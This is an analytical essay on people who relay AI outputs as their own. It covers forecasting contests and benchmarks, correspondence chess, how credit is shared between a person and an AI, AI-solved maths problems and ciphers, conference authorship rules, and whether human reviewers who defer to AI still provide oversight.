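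How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. An entrant who wants to place well on fifty questions may lose little by skipping the process. A health official who is planning hospital capacity, and is told there is a 7% chance of respiratory infections halving by 2040, also needs to know what might change that forecast, such as a promising vaccine trial. The AI's reasoning may explain this, but the official has to read it. Csaszar and colleagues expect people's most useful work to move to framing the question, gathering the information and acting on the answer, all of which require some understanding of the subject.

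Relayers also miss out on practice. Forecasters learn partly by committing to a number and later finding out how wrong it was, but relayers see only the AI's errors. Lange calls the gradual loss of professional competence "expertise atrophy" and worries that doctors, lawyers and engineers who always defer to AI will become unable to check its recommendations.

The experiments on combining people with AI provide little evidence about how quickly skills fade. The typical study in the 2024 review lasted a single session, with about 30 tasks and no feedback, which is too short to show such a decline. Vaccaro and colleagues say in *AutoAnalysis* that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

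A forecaster can avoid some of the loss by writing down their own number first, submitting the AI's, and scoring both when the answer is known. This keeps them in practice without losing them any points, and over time it shows whether they have anything to add. It also takes up most of the time that relaying would have saved.

Someone who has lost the skill may also fail to notice when the AI is wrong, as many people did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The contrast between the birds and the hotel reviews suggests how relaying could lead to more relaying. A person who starts out good enough to correct the AI, then relays for years without practising, may lose so much skill that their corrections make its answers worse. Relaying would then be their most accurate option on ordinary questions, and they would struggle to spot the unusual ones that the AI gets wrong.

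## What does a contest score say about the skill of someone who relays?

Relaying a better forecaster's predictions can be a sound way to compete under a proper scoring rule, but the score then mainly measures that forecaster's skill. The relayer's own forecasting could get worse for years without affecting their contest results, because the score depends only on the numbers they submit.

### Measuring people against the AI

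Suppose an AI gives an event an 80% chance. One entrant relays the 80%, while a second notices something the AI missed and enters 90%. If the event happens, the relayer's Brier score is 0.04 and the second entrant's is 0.01. Someone who answered 50% would score 0.25. The relayer beats that score by 0.21 and the second entrant beats it by 0.24, so the two look almost equally skilled.

An entrant's added value is how much better they score on the same questions than the AI forecast available to everyone. Here it is 0 for the relayer and 0.03 for the forecaster.

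One question can't show that entering 90% was wise. If the event had not happened, the forecaster would have scored 0.81 and the AI 0.64, for an added value of −0.17. Over many such questions, the forecaster gains an average of 0.01 per question if the true chance is 90% (0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.17), and loses an average of 0.01 if it is 80%, as the AI estimated.

Real insight also takes many questions to show up in the scores. Even if the forecaster's 90% is exactly right every time, the value they add has a standard deviation of 0.06 from question to question. Over a fifty-question Metaculus Cup, the average has a standard error of about 0.0085, nearly as large as the expected gain of 0.01. It would take 144 independent questions for the expected gain to reach two standard errors, and few people could improve on a good AI by ten percentage points that often.

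Scoring people against the AI does not change their ranking if everyone answers the same questions, because the organiser compares every entrant with the same number. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) checked this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, with market prices as the reference, and the rankings were identical every time. Only the zero point changes, which can affect how people read a leaderboard, because a whole field of entrants might comfortably beat a 50% guess and still have no added value over the AI.

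### The copier line on ForecastBench

ForecastBench closely resembles a contest full of relayers, although most of its entrants are AI systems and the forecast they can copy is a market price. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For those questions, the question set includes the price, or the crowd's forecast, from ten days before entries are due.

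In August 2026, a writer using the name Dominus worked out what an entrant would score by submitting that price unchanged (Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*). ForecastBench already compares each entrant's Brier score with the market's, then converts the result to its 100-point index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(d + C))

Here d is how much worse the entrant's Brier score was than the market's, and C is the market's average Brier score, which was 0.0769 on 11 August. An entrant who matches the market has a d of zero and scores 72.26. But the benchmark uses the market price on the day entries are due, and the older price that entrants see is less accurate by 0.0076. Copying it gives a score of 70.93, which is the copier line.

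| Forecast submitted on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The supplied price, unchanged | 70.93 |
| The market price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Median of the superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the best AI system on these questions | 76.6 |

The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above the copier line and Cassi scored 5.67 above it, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries were at or below it. The price helped ForecastBench's test models a lot, but they would have scored nearly three points more if they had submitted it unchanged. People in experiments made the same mistake when they adjusted a better forecaster's answers and made them worse.

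Some entries above the line may just have been lucky. Dominus tested the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters did without the correction. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries could be roughly level with the market, and if none of them had a real edge, about two would seem to beat it by chance.

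Dominus still takes those two results (uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017) seriously, because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. That reasoning is fair for the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024 and were always the benchmark's main human comparison. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to it for ranking so high, presumably on many of the same questions.

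The count of 442 is also a little harsh. Dominus describes these entries as worse than the price entrants were shown, but the test compares them with the newer price from the due date. An entrant who copied the older price exactly could therefore count as significantly worse than the market.

How far anyone can beat the score for matching the market depends on the questions. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100%. If the market gives 95% to something that then happens, even a perfect forecast improves on its Brier score by only 0.0025. The score for matching the market also changes as questions resolve, and it fell from 76.31 in April to 72.26 in August. Over the same period, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 without any change to their forecasts, because the questions in the pool had become harder.

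Some models seem to copy the market prices they are shown. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point. It was the best model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the matter, cited the 0.994 figure when it disputed the claim that AIs had caught up.

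A high correlation does not prove copying, since a system that reasons well will often end up close to a good market's price. The system might also look up a live price instead of using the supplied one. The 26 exact matches are better evidence of copying than the correlation is.

The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." If that person submitted 36%, they would get the same score as someone who copied the price, however carefully they had assessed it.

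A forecaster who falls below the copier line might still know something useful. To test for this, Vaticinus Research fitted one statistical model to market prices alone and another to prices plus an entrant's forecasts, then compared the probability each gave to what actually happened. Adding an ordinary AI model's forecasts raised the natural log of that probability by about 0.001, enough to move a 70% forecast of the actual outcome to 70.07%. This gain did not grow between 2024 and 2026. Adding a superforecaster's forecasts raised it by about 0.09, enough to move 70% to about 77%.

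The human figure comes from a single round in 2024, and the measure is too noisy to rank individuals. When Vaticinus Research split the questions in half at random, AI entrants' ranks on one half barely predicted their ranks on the other. An organiser could use the measure to assess whether human entrants as a group know things the AI does not, but not to identify the best human entrant.

### Luck among people who relay the same model

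Two people who submit the same numbers at the same time will tie. But people who relay the same model's answers usually submit slightly different numbers, because the answers vary from run to run. These differences can produce a ranking that looks convincing.

Suppose a hundred people relay one model's forecasts on fifty questions. The forecasts typically vary by about 4.5 points between runs, and the model's average Brier score is 0.15. If the variations are independent, the hundred people's average scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.005, and the luckiest person will beat the group's average by about 0.012. That is slightly more than the 0.01 that the forecaster with real insight could expect to gain by being right on every question where the AI was ten points off.

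A relayer's score also depends on when they ask. On ForecastBench, copying the price from the due date instead of the one from ten days earlier improves the score by 1.33 index points. Bastani and colleagues pointed out that the models copying old prices could have improved by checking the current ones. Someone who asks an AI for a forecast just before the deadline likewise benefits from more recent news, and though asking late is sensible, it takes no insight into the question.

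Coverage can matter even more where standings add up the scores. One bot maker estimated that its bot lost about 150 points by missing ten questions, according to a Metaculus summary of its tournaments. The same bot lost 80 points on one question because of a unit error. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, about 150 points separated first and second place. FutureSearch's bot had one of the five best average scores in that tournament but finished 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions. It may also have been lucky on those 51.

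Bots that share a model are a fair stand-in for people who pass on a model's answers. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used the model DeepSeek-R1 but searched for news in different ways. Metaculus concluded that noise could explain the differences in their scores. That may go a little too far, since the confidence intervals for three of the search methods were entirely below the interval for the news service AskNews. But the best two methods averaged 3.47 and 3.23 points per question, and the 3.47 could easily have been five points higher or lower.

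Relaying makes it harder to choose experts by their track records. A good record built by relaying predicts good forecasts as long as the person keeps using the same source on similar questions. That may satisfy someone who only wants accurate numbers, though they could get the same numbers from the AI. But suppose a hospital hires the winner of a forecasting contest to estimate next winter's admissions from confidential records that staff may not give to an AI. If the winner relayed every answer, the win is no evidence that they can do the job. Hiring the whole top five would not help if they all relayed answers from the same model.

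Asking for explanations is less of a safeguard than it used to be, because an AI that supplies a forecast can also supply a clear explanation. This weakens otherwise sensible criteria like those of Metaculus, which selects its professional forecasters for past accuracy and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly.

### What engines did to correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them consult chess programs, called engines. Top players now have access to similar machines, so the game gives some idea of what happens to a contest when everyone can get excellent advice.

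Correspondence chess games increasingly end in draws. In the first world championship final, from 1950 to 1953, 26% of games were drawn, according to figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. The share was 43% in the tenth final, around 1980, 68% in the twentieth, which ended in 2011, and 93% in the thirtieth, which ended in 2019. Engines can't explain the whole rise, because it began long before they were strong.

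The 32nd final, from 2020 to 2022, had slightly fewer draws, at 87.5%. But the player who came last lost 13 of 16 games, so the other sixteen players had at most four decisive games among themselves, out of 120. Three players had shared the previous title. Tani (2026) told the federation's congress in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that more than half of the games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, all of them draws.

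Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he credits "considerable fortune" and says that one of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards's score is poor evidence that he was the best of the seventeen finalists, though he is plainly an excellent player.

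Strong players did more than relay engine moves, and those who understood what their engines missed could still contribute moves of their own. Edwards describes an earlier game in which the engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. He found a different rook move that led to a won endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with another new move, which he thought of himself and then checked by computer.

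Edwards thinks newer neural-network engines have removed most of those opportunities. One of his games in the 32nd final ended in a draw. He had a slow plan that he believed would work, but it needed more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after fifty. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the draw rate at around 98% in many tournaments and describes a trial of a scoring system that distinguishes between draws.

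A forecasting contest could lose most of its power to identify skill without its leaderboard looking any different. Forecasters with nearly identical advice still get different scores because their numbers differ slightly, so there is a full ranking and usually a single winner. The problem would probably be easier to see in chess, where games between equally well-advised players mostly end in draws.

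In chess, extra skill also makes no difference if both players avoid serious mistakes, because the game is then drawn. But a forecaster who has information the AI lacks can still improve on its probability, however good it is.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

A person who does well with an AI's help may be good at the task, good at working with the AI, or both. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to estimate the two abilities separately. They analysed 11,008 answers that 667 people gave to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People first worked alone, then with one of two chatbots, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

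Working alone, people got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama 39%. After allowing for differences between people and questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. The average person would have scored much lower by just relaying Llama's answers. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, so just relaying its answers would have lowered their scores too.

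People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which is further evidence that they were doing more than adopting its answers. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one on 25 to 29% of questions, depending on the chatbot, and from right to wrong on about 9 to 12%.

People who performed best alone often, but not always, performed best with AI. Among those who had answered six questions alone, solo ability and ability with AI had a correlation of 0.64 (uncertainty range 0.48 to 0.79). Even at 0.79, solo ability would leave 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained. Working with AI also narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers by about 59%, so a contest that allows AI would reorder its entrants and bring their scores closer together.

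People solved problems better with the chatbot if their messages showed a better grasp of what information it had and what else it needed. These people were no better than others at solving problems alone, which suggests a skill that a test without AI would miss.

The estimates of individual ability are rough, however. People answered only about three questions alone on average, and Riedl and Weidmann limit their conclusions to the group as a whole. The chatbots are also old. With a model that gets nearly every question right, a skilled user would have less to add, and ability with AI might largely mean not interfering.

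Back-and-forth conversation may have been essential. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to older experiments in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's recommendation and explanation without being able to reply. Compared with people working alone, those who saw the recommendation did better where the AI was right and worse on every question it got wrong. They also varied nearly as much in how readily they followed the AI as in how good their own judgment was.

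In a contest where entrants can take advice from an AI, the most trusting entrants would move up or down the leaderboard depending on how accurate the AI was. Their scores could change even if their own ability stayed the same.

### Is choosing a model a skill?

A relayer still has to choose which AI to ask, and that can matter a great deal. In the first four Metaculus bot tournaments, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the biggest difference between bots was whether they used one of the best available models. Metaculus's own simple bots placed fourth, sixth, first and second in those tournaments.

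A relayer could raise their score just by choosing a different model setting from a menu. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models both normally and with a setting that lets them reason for longer, and all eight scored higher with that setting. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points per question with it and 4.6 without it.

Knowing which model to relay is useful, but that knowledge is easy to copy and goes out of date quickly. A simple bot running GPT-4o came fourth in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the next tournament and second to last in the one after that. Anyone who had relayed GPT-4o throughout would have fallen from near the top to near the bottom in about six months without doing anything differently.

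As more people learn to use the best models, model choice does less to separate them. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey were using one of the best models. Metaculus noted that the software they built around the model then made much more difference. This software can run several searches, ask for several forecasts and combine the results. The best five bots with it beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question, about as much as nine months of progress in the models. The best simple bot fell to 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026.

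Building such a system takes skill, but more in engineering than in judging elections or epidemics. It does not seem to require a company, since hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026. Writing a clever prompt counts for less, since, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, prompting alone can't raise a weaker model to the level of the best ones.

It is harder to tell which choices led to higher scores. After the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus used a survey of bot makers to test whether 33 features of the bots were linked to their scores. None had a statistically significant link after correction for the number of tests. The strongest link was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, a correlation of 0.42. Only prize winners had to answer the survey, which could have distorted the results.

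A relayer who claims to be good at choosing models could be compared with someone who always uses the top model on a public leaderboard. Matching that person's results would show only that the relayer can read a leaderboard. Doing better over several seasons would be evidence of skill at choosing, unless the relayer was just paying for better models. In early 2025, the simple bot that won Metaculus's tournament ran on OpenAI's o1, which most of the other bot makers had avoided because of its cost, according to Wilson and Bash. Someone who relayed o1's forecasts that season might have had better judgment than the others, or only more money to spend.

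## Who deserves the credit for a relayed win?

Someone who wins a forecasting contest by relaying an AI has still won, even if the score is weak evidence of their ability. Whether they deserve the credit depends partly on what "credit" means. It can mean praise for ability, authorship (having your name on the work), prize money or responsibility for errors. When one person does a job alone, all four go to that person, so people rarely need to distinguish them.

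Winnings, blame and credit for skill can easily go to different parties. If a bot wins money in a contest, its maker collects the money, perhaps without knowing anything about the questions. In the Avianca case, the judge fined Peter LoDuca, among others, because he had signed the brief containing ChatGPT's invented court decisions. If the decisions had been real, nobody would have praised LoDuca's skill at legal research.

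Someone who relays an AI's answer can deserve blame when it is wrong without deserving praise for ability when it is right. LoDuca deserved blame because he had a duty to look up the cases and could easily have done so. Praise for ability requires that the person used some. The objection that this is unfair is more persuasive about prize money. An entrant who spends $400 on AI forecasts and may win nothing has a fair claim to the prize if the rules allow relaying.

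### Knowing something and deserving credit for it

Virtue epistemology is a branch of philosophy that explains knowledge in terms of people's intellectual abilities. Ernest Sosa, in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), compares a belief to an archer's shot. He calls a shot "apt" only if it hits the target because it was skilful. If one gust of wind blows a good shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is skilful and hits the target but is not apt. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence.

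John Greco defends a similar view in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (2003). He argues that when we say someone knows something, we credit them for getting it right, and their abilities must be an important part of why they did. This explains why a lucky guess isn't knowledge. It also seems to rule out credit for a relayer, whose answers are good because of the AI's abilities.

Jennifer Lackey objected to this view in *Why We Don't Deserve Credit for Everything We Know* (2007). In her example, Morris has just arrived in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city very well and tells him it is two blocks east. Morris now knows where the tower is, but his belief is true almost entirely because of what the passer-by knew. Lackey concludes that people can know things without deserving credit for them.

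Morris did use some ability, since he asked an adult rather than a toddler and understood the answer. But if such a small contribution is enough for credit, then someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right also deserves credit. That person used their ability to read a clock, yet they don't know the time. A credit theory therefore needs a standard low enough to include Morris and high enough to exclude the clock reader, and Lackey doubts that there is one.

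Greco replied in *The Nature of Ability and the Purpose of Knowledge* (2007) that people can share credit. A footballer who receives a brilliant pass and kicks the ball into an open net deserves some credit for the goal, even though the passer deserves more. A player who isn't paying attention when the ball bounces off his head and into the net deserves none. On this view Morris is like the first player, because he used his own ability to get information from other people.

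A relayer who compared several AIs' records and picked the best one also resembles the player with the open net. Someone who submits whatever their phone's default chatbot produces is closer to the inattentive player, although they did mean to enter. Greco's reply shows that a person can deserve some credit when somebody else did most of the work, but not how much. A leaderboard, like a list of goalscorers, records easy and difficult successes in the same way.

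Sosa argues that the competence behind a true belief can be spread across several people, with only part of it in the believer. On this view, credit for a relayed forecast would go to a team that includes the entrant, the AI's developers and the journalists whose articles the AI used. This describes more accurately who produced the forecast, but a contest that lists one name per entry can't credit the whole team.

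Wayne Riggs argued in *Two Problems of Easy Credit* (2009) that Lackey's objection depends on an ambiguity. Giving people credit for something can mean praising them for it or just attributing it to them as their own doing. Morris's belief is attributable to him, but he need not deserve praise for it. This distinction fits relaying best. Relayers chose to submit the answer, so they are responsible for it and can perhaps collect a prize, but that choice alone does not earn them praise for forecasting.

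An organiser can accept that a relayer has excellent grounds for believing a 7% forecast and still decide that the award for forecasting skill should go to somebody else. That decision doesn't require settling the argument about Morris, because Lackey's objection targets the claim that knowledge always requires credit.

### Dividing ten points between a person and an AI

If the credit belongs to a team, we should be able to say what each member contributed. Suppose an AI alone would score 10 points in a contest, and a person working with it also scores 10. The person's marginal contribution is the joint score minus the AI's solo score, which is 10 − 10 = 0.

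The result changes if the rules require an AI to enter with a person. The AI alone then scores nothing, so the person's marginal contribution is 10. But the person alone would also score nothing, so the AI's marginal contribution is 10 too. The contributions add up to 20, although there are only 10 points to divide.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), avoids that problem. It imagines the members joining one at a time, measures how much each adds on joining, and averages the results over every possible order. If the person joins first, they add 0 and the AI then adds 10. If the AI joins first, it adds 0 and the person adds 10. Each therefore gets an average of 5. With two members, the calculation reduces to

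person's share = ½ × (person alone + together − AI alone)

| Situation | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Person's marginal contribution | Person's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can enter by itself | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| AI needs a person to enter | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Person has some ability but relays | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Person makes the AI's forecasts worse | 4 | 10 | 8 | −2 | 1 |
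| Person improves the AI's forecasts | 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 3 |

A person who could have scored 4 alone gets 2 points for relaying, the average of the 4 they would add if they joined first and the 0 they would add if they joined second. They get those 2 points for ability they never used. Someone who lowers the score by interfering with the AI's forecasts still gets 1 point, which is hard to defend as a measure of what they did for the team.

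Marginal contribution is the better guide to whether a person was worth including, but it is a poor way to share credit among members who could replace one another. If two AIs would each score 10 alone and also score 10 together, each has a marginal contribution of 0. The Shapley value gives them 5 each.

The Shapley value divides the whole total and gives equal shares to members who add equally. But it also depends on what people would have done in combinations that never occurred. That makes sense in a negotiation, where someone who can manage alone can ask for more, but it makes less sense when the aim is to praise people for what they did.

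The 5 points for a person the AI needs in order to enter also depend on that person being hard to replace. If any one of nine people could submit the AI's forecasts, a given person adds 10 points only when the AI joins first and they join second, which happens in 1 in 90 orders (1/10 × 1/9). Each person's share is then about 0.11 points instead of 5, and the AI's share rises from 5 to 9.

### Open problems solved from one prompt

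In spring 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, solved a 60-year-old problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), Price gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro the problem statement and no other information. He posted the model's solution on a website that collects Erdős problems. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reported that the problem had defeated some prominent mathematicians and that the AI seems to have used a new method. Price did not know which problem he had solved, according to heise online's *Creative solution*.

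Price doesn't deserve praise for mathematical ability, since anyone with the same subscription could have pasted in the same text. He is rather like one of the nine interchangeable entrants, except that only he tried the problem. He does deserve thanks for trying it and making the answer public, because the solution might otherwise have appeared later, though it is hard to know how much later.

An AI's success can also leave nobody to praise in the usual way. In May, AI disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, this one 80 years old. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* attributes the success to a willingness to suppose that Erdős was wrong and to keep applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample. It adds that a graduate student who had done that "would now be a celebrity". The earlier mathematicians who developed those approaches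 also have a claim to some credit, as does Will Sawin of Princeton, who later improved the AI's result.

OpenAI then did much the same thing on a far larger scale. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, released 722 papers by the model in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

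If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced something worth releasing on about 9% of the problems. Someone with no mathematical training who tried 30 similar problems with that model could expect nearly three such results. Three solved problems would once have been strong evidence of talent, but here they would mostly show that the person had access to the model and made enough attempts.

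One of OpenAI's papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. A computer had checked the proof, but when Aaronson wrote this, the day after the release, people had understood almost none of the new proofs. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she had to ask an AI, GPT-6 Astra, for two of its central claims, which it put together from statements scattered through the paper.

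A rule that gives all the credit to whoever first produces a proof would therefore reward someone for writing a prompt and give nothing to the person who works out what the proof means. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss such problems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends placing less value on being first when AI tools can supply the argument with relatively little work. It also recommends giving credit for turning an AI's proof into readable mathematics. Independent proofs and partial progress would earn credit even when an AI's work overlaps with them, so Moshkovitz's years of work would still count.

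### Choosing the problem, checking the answer and paying

Carter Church, an AI engineer, deserves more credit for decoding a letter in September 2026 than someone who only passes on an AI's output. Napoleon's stepson Eugène had sent the letter in cipher to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809, and nobody had read it since. Church gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image, and the model broke the cipher in six hours, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*.

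*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. But he did more than relay the answer. Before announcing it, he spent some evenings going over it, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it.

Church also chose the problem. The letter had been sitting in an online archive, and he says historians leave many such ciphers alone because they have more important things to do. Finding a neglected problem that a new tool can solve is a contribution, even if solving it takes one prompt. As answers become easier to get, knowing what to ask should account for more of the value of research. Harvard CMSA accordingly wants departments to credit new questions, conjectures and research directions.

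Picking the next item from a famous list takes much less judgment. Tomokiyo told AFP that since mid-September people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on his list. Someone else would therefore probably have picked any given cipher soon. Most of the credit for choosing the Erdős problems belongs to Erdős, who posed them, and to the people who collected them.

The credit for checking should depend on how hard the answer is to check. Church points out that a wrong key has almost no chance of turning the symbols into a coherent letter that fits the history, so a correct solution is fairly easy to recognise, although it still took some work to confirm. A computer can check a suitably written proof without human judgment. Nobody can confirm a forecast until the event, so a checker who catches bad forecasts beforehand adds something that is hard to get elsewhere.

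Whoever pays for an attempt also makes it possible. If it takes 4,000 attempts to get 372 results, the funder pays for the failures too, which few people could afford to do themselves. Paying gives someone a reasonable claim to a share of the prize money and an acknowledgement, but not to praise for mathematical ability.

Harvard CMSA suggests that large projects could list who did what, as laboratory sciences often do, with roles such as investigation, validation, writing and obtaining funding. Church's entry might list him as choosing the letter, running the model and checking the result, and Tomokiyo as verifying it. Nobody would then have to decide how many points each task is worth, but the list depends on people describing their own roles honestly.

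A fairer list of contributors would not help everyone who loses out. Tomokiyo had "mixed feelings" about AI solving the puzzles so easily, and another code-breaker told him, "I feel useless." For hobbyists, much of the reward was the satisfaction of solving a cipher first.

### Authors who can answer for a paper

Most academic publishers have settled one part of the question by refusing to list AI systems as authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, has told journals since 2023 not to list chatbots as authors because chatbots cannot take responsibility for a paper. It also expects human authors to have made a substantial contribution, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it.

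A fully relayed paper might have nobody who meets all those conditions. The AI did the work but cannot be accountable for it, and the person who can be accountable contributed little. If the paper still names that person as its author, readers may reasonably assume that he or she did the research.

Conferences are becoming more willing to accept such papers if people disclose how they made them. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2027 conference will let authors use AI to create content if they disclose this and take full responsibility. FAccT still does not allow AI authors.

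The mathematician Max Lieblich proposes crediting an AI as we would a person, making it a coauthor if its contribution is substantive and thanking it in the acknowledgements if it only assisted, according to Torres's summary in *No. 031* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track* (2026). Lieblich also thinks that asking people to "disclose" AI use implies they should be ashamed of it. Under his proposal, the list of authors would show more accurately who did the work but less accurately who is accountable for it. Publishers who want to use one list for both purposes have to choose between them, and so far they have mostly chosen accountability.

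STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, went further for 2027 and asked authors to show that they understand their papers. Its organisers worried that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or why they matter. Such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference, and their papers could swamp the reviewers. STOC has therefore limited each person to five submissions and made the papers public with their authors' names. It also requires every author to be human and asks authors to disclose any substantial AI use.

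Submissions to STOC have roughly doubled despite the limit, from about 800 in each of the previous two years to 1,665 on the latest public list. STOC had expected 1,200 to 1,600. There might have been far more without the limit, since it stops any one person from submitting hundreds of AI-written papers, but the total can still grow when many more people submit one or two each.

Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. AI can help with the slides, but STOC does not allow AI-generated presentations. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

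Someone who pasted in a problem and never read the proof would struggle to make that video. But viewers can't ask follow-up questions of a recording, and an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand much less. Even a speaker who understands the result may have learned it from the AI last week. The video is enough for STOC's purpose of having useful talks, but not for deciding who had the ideas.

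Hiring committees care more about who had the ideas, because they want to predict what a candidate will do next. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example through a blackboard talk.

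A candidate who can choose only three papers gains little by generating thirty. Live questions are also a better test than a recorded video, since an interviewer can change an assumption and ask what happens to the proof. The cut-off date does favour people with long records from before July 2026, since a new graduate may have only the three papers. A candidate might also understand an AI's proof and explain it superbly. That skill is valuable in a teacher or expositor, but it is weak evidence that the candidate could have found the proof.

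Fortnow doubts that written disclosures will help much, because candidates will word them carefully once their careers depend on them. Recommendation letters used to help committees work out who did what, but many now seem to be AI-generated. He also asks whether departments are rewarding good prompting and access to more expensive models. A blackboard talk helps with part of that problem by showing what a candidate can do without the model, but a candidate who could afford more attempts will still have had better results to choose from.

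## Can a person who relays an AI still oversee it?

A department that hires a mathematician who only relays AI proofs gets a weaker colleague than it expected. If a hospital or bank has someone check its AI who only passes on the AI's outputs, it may lose the check altogether, and its records may not show the loss.

A human check catches an AI's mistakes only if the person tends to be right when the AI is wrong. Suppose a bank's AI assesses 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. If an independent reviewer misses a fifth of those errors, 10 wrong decisions get through. If the reviewer relays the AI's answers, all 50 do. Either way, the file for each wrong decision that gets through records the same answer from both the AI and the reviewer.

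Many files together are more informative than a single file. The independent reviewer rejects about 4% of the AI's answers, so they have less than a 2% chance of approving 100 in a row. But if the AI made only one mistake per 1,000 applications, the same reviewer would have a 45% chance of approving 1,000 in a row. The more accurate the AI is, the longer it takes to distinguish a careful reviewer from someone who just relays its answers. A bank can find out sooner by including applications with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

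Reviewers who think for themselves can still make the same mistakes as the AI. Suppose a reviewer decides every application alone and is wrong 20% of the time. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's, the reviewer misses 10 of the AI's 50 errors. If the correlation is 0.2, the reviewer misses about 27. If it is 0.39, the average Kohli found between pairs of AI models, the reviewer misses 44. A reviewer who checks one AI's answers by asking another may therefore catch few of its errors.

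Even if the errors are independent, this reviewer will also object to about 190 of the AI's 950 correct answers. If the reviewer has the final say, the bank will make 200 wrong decisions, four times as many as the AI would make alone. To benefit from an independent opinion, the bank needs a good way to settle disagreements.

### A second person to break ties

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested one way to do this, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without the AI's help.

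The researchers compared the tree with the usual arrangement, AI-as-adviser, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation and then makes the final decision. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They took answers that people had given without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided for every possible pair of people, rather than running the tree live.

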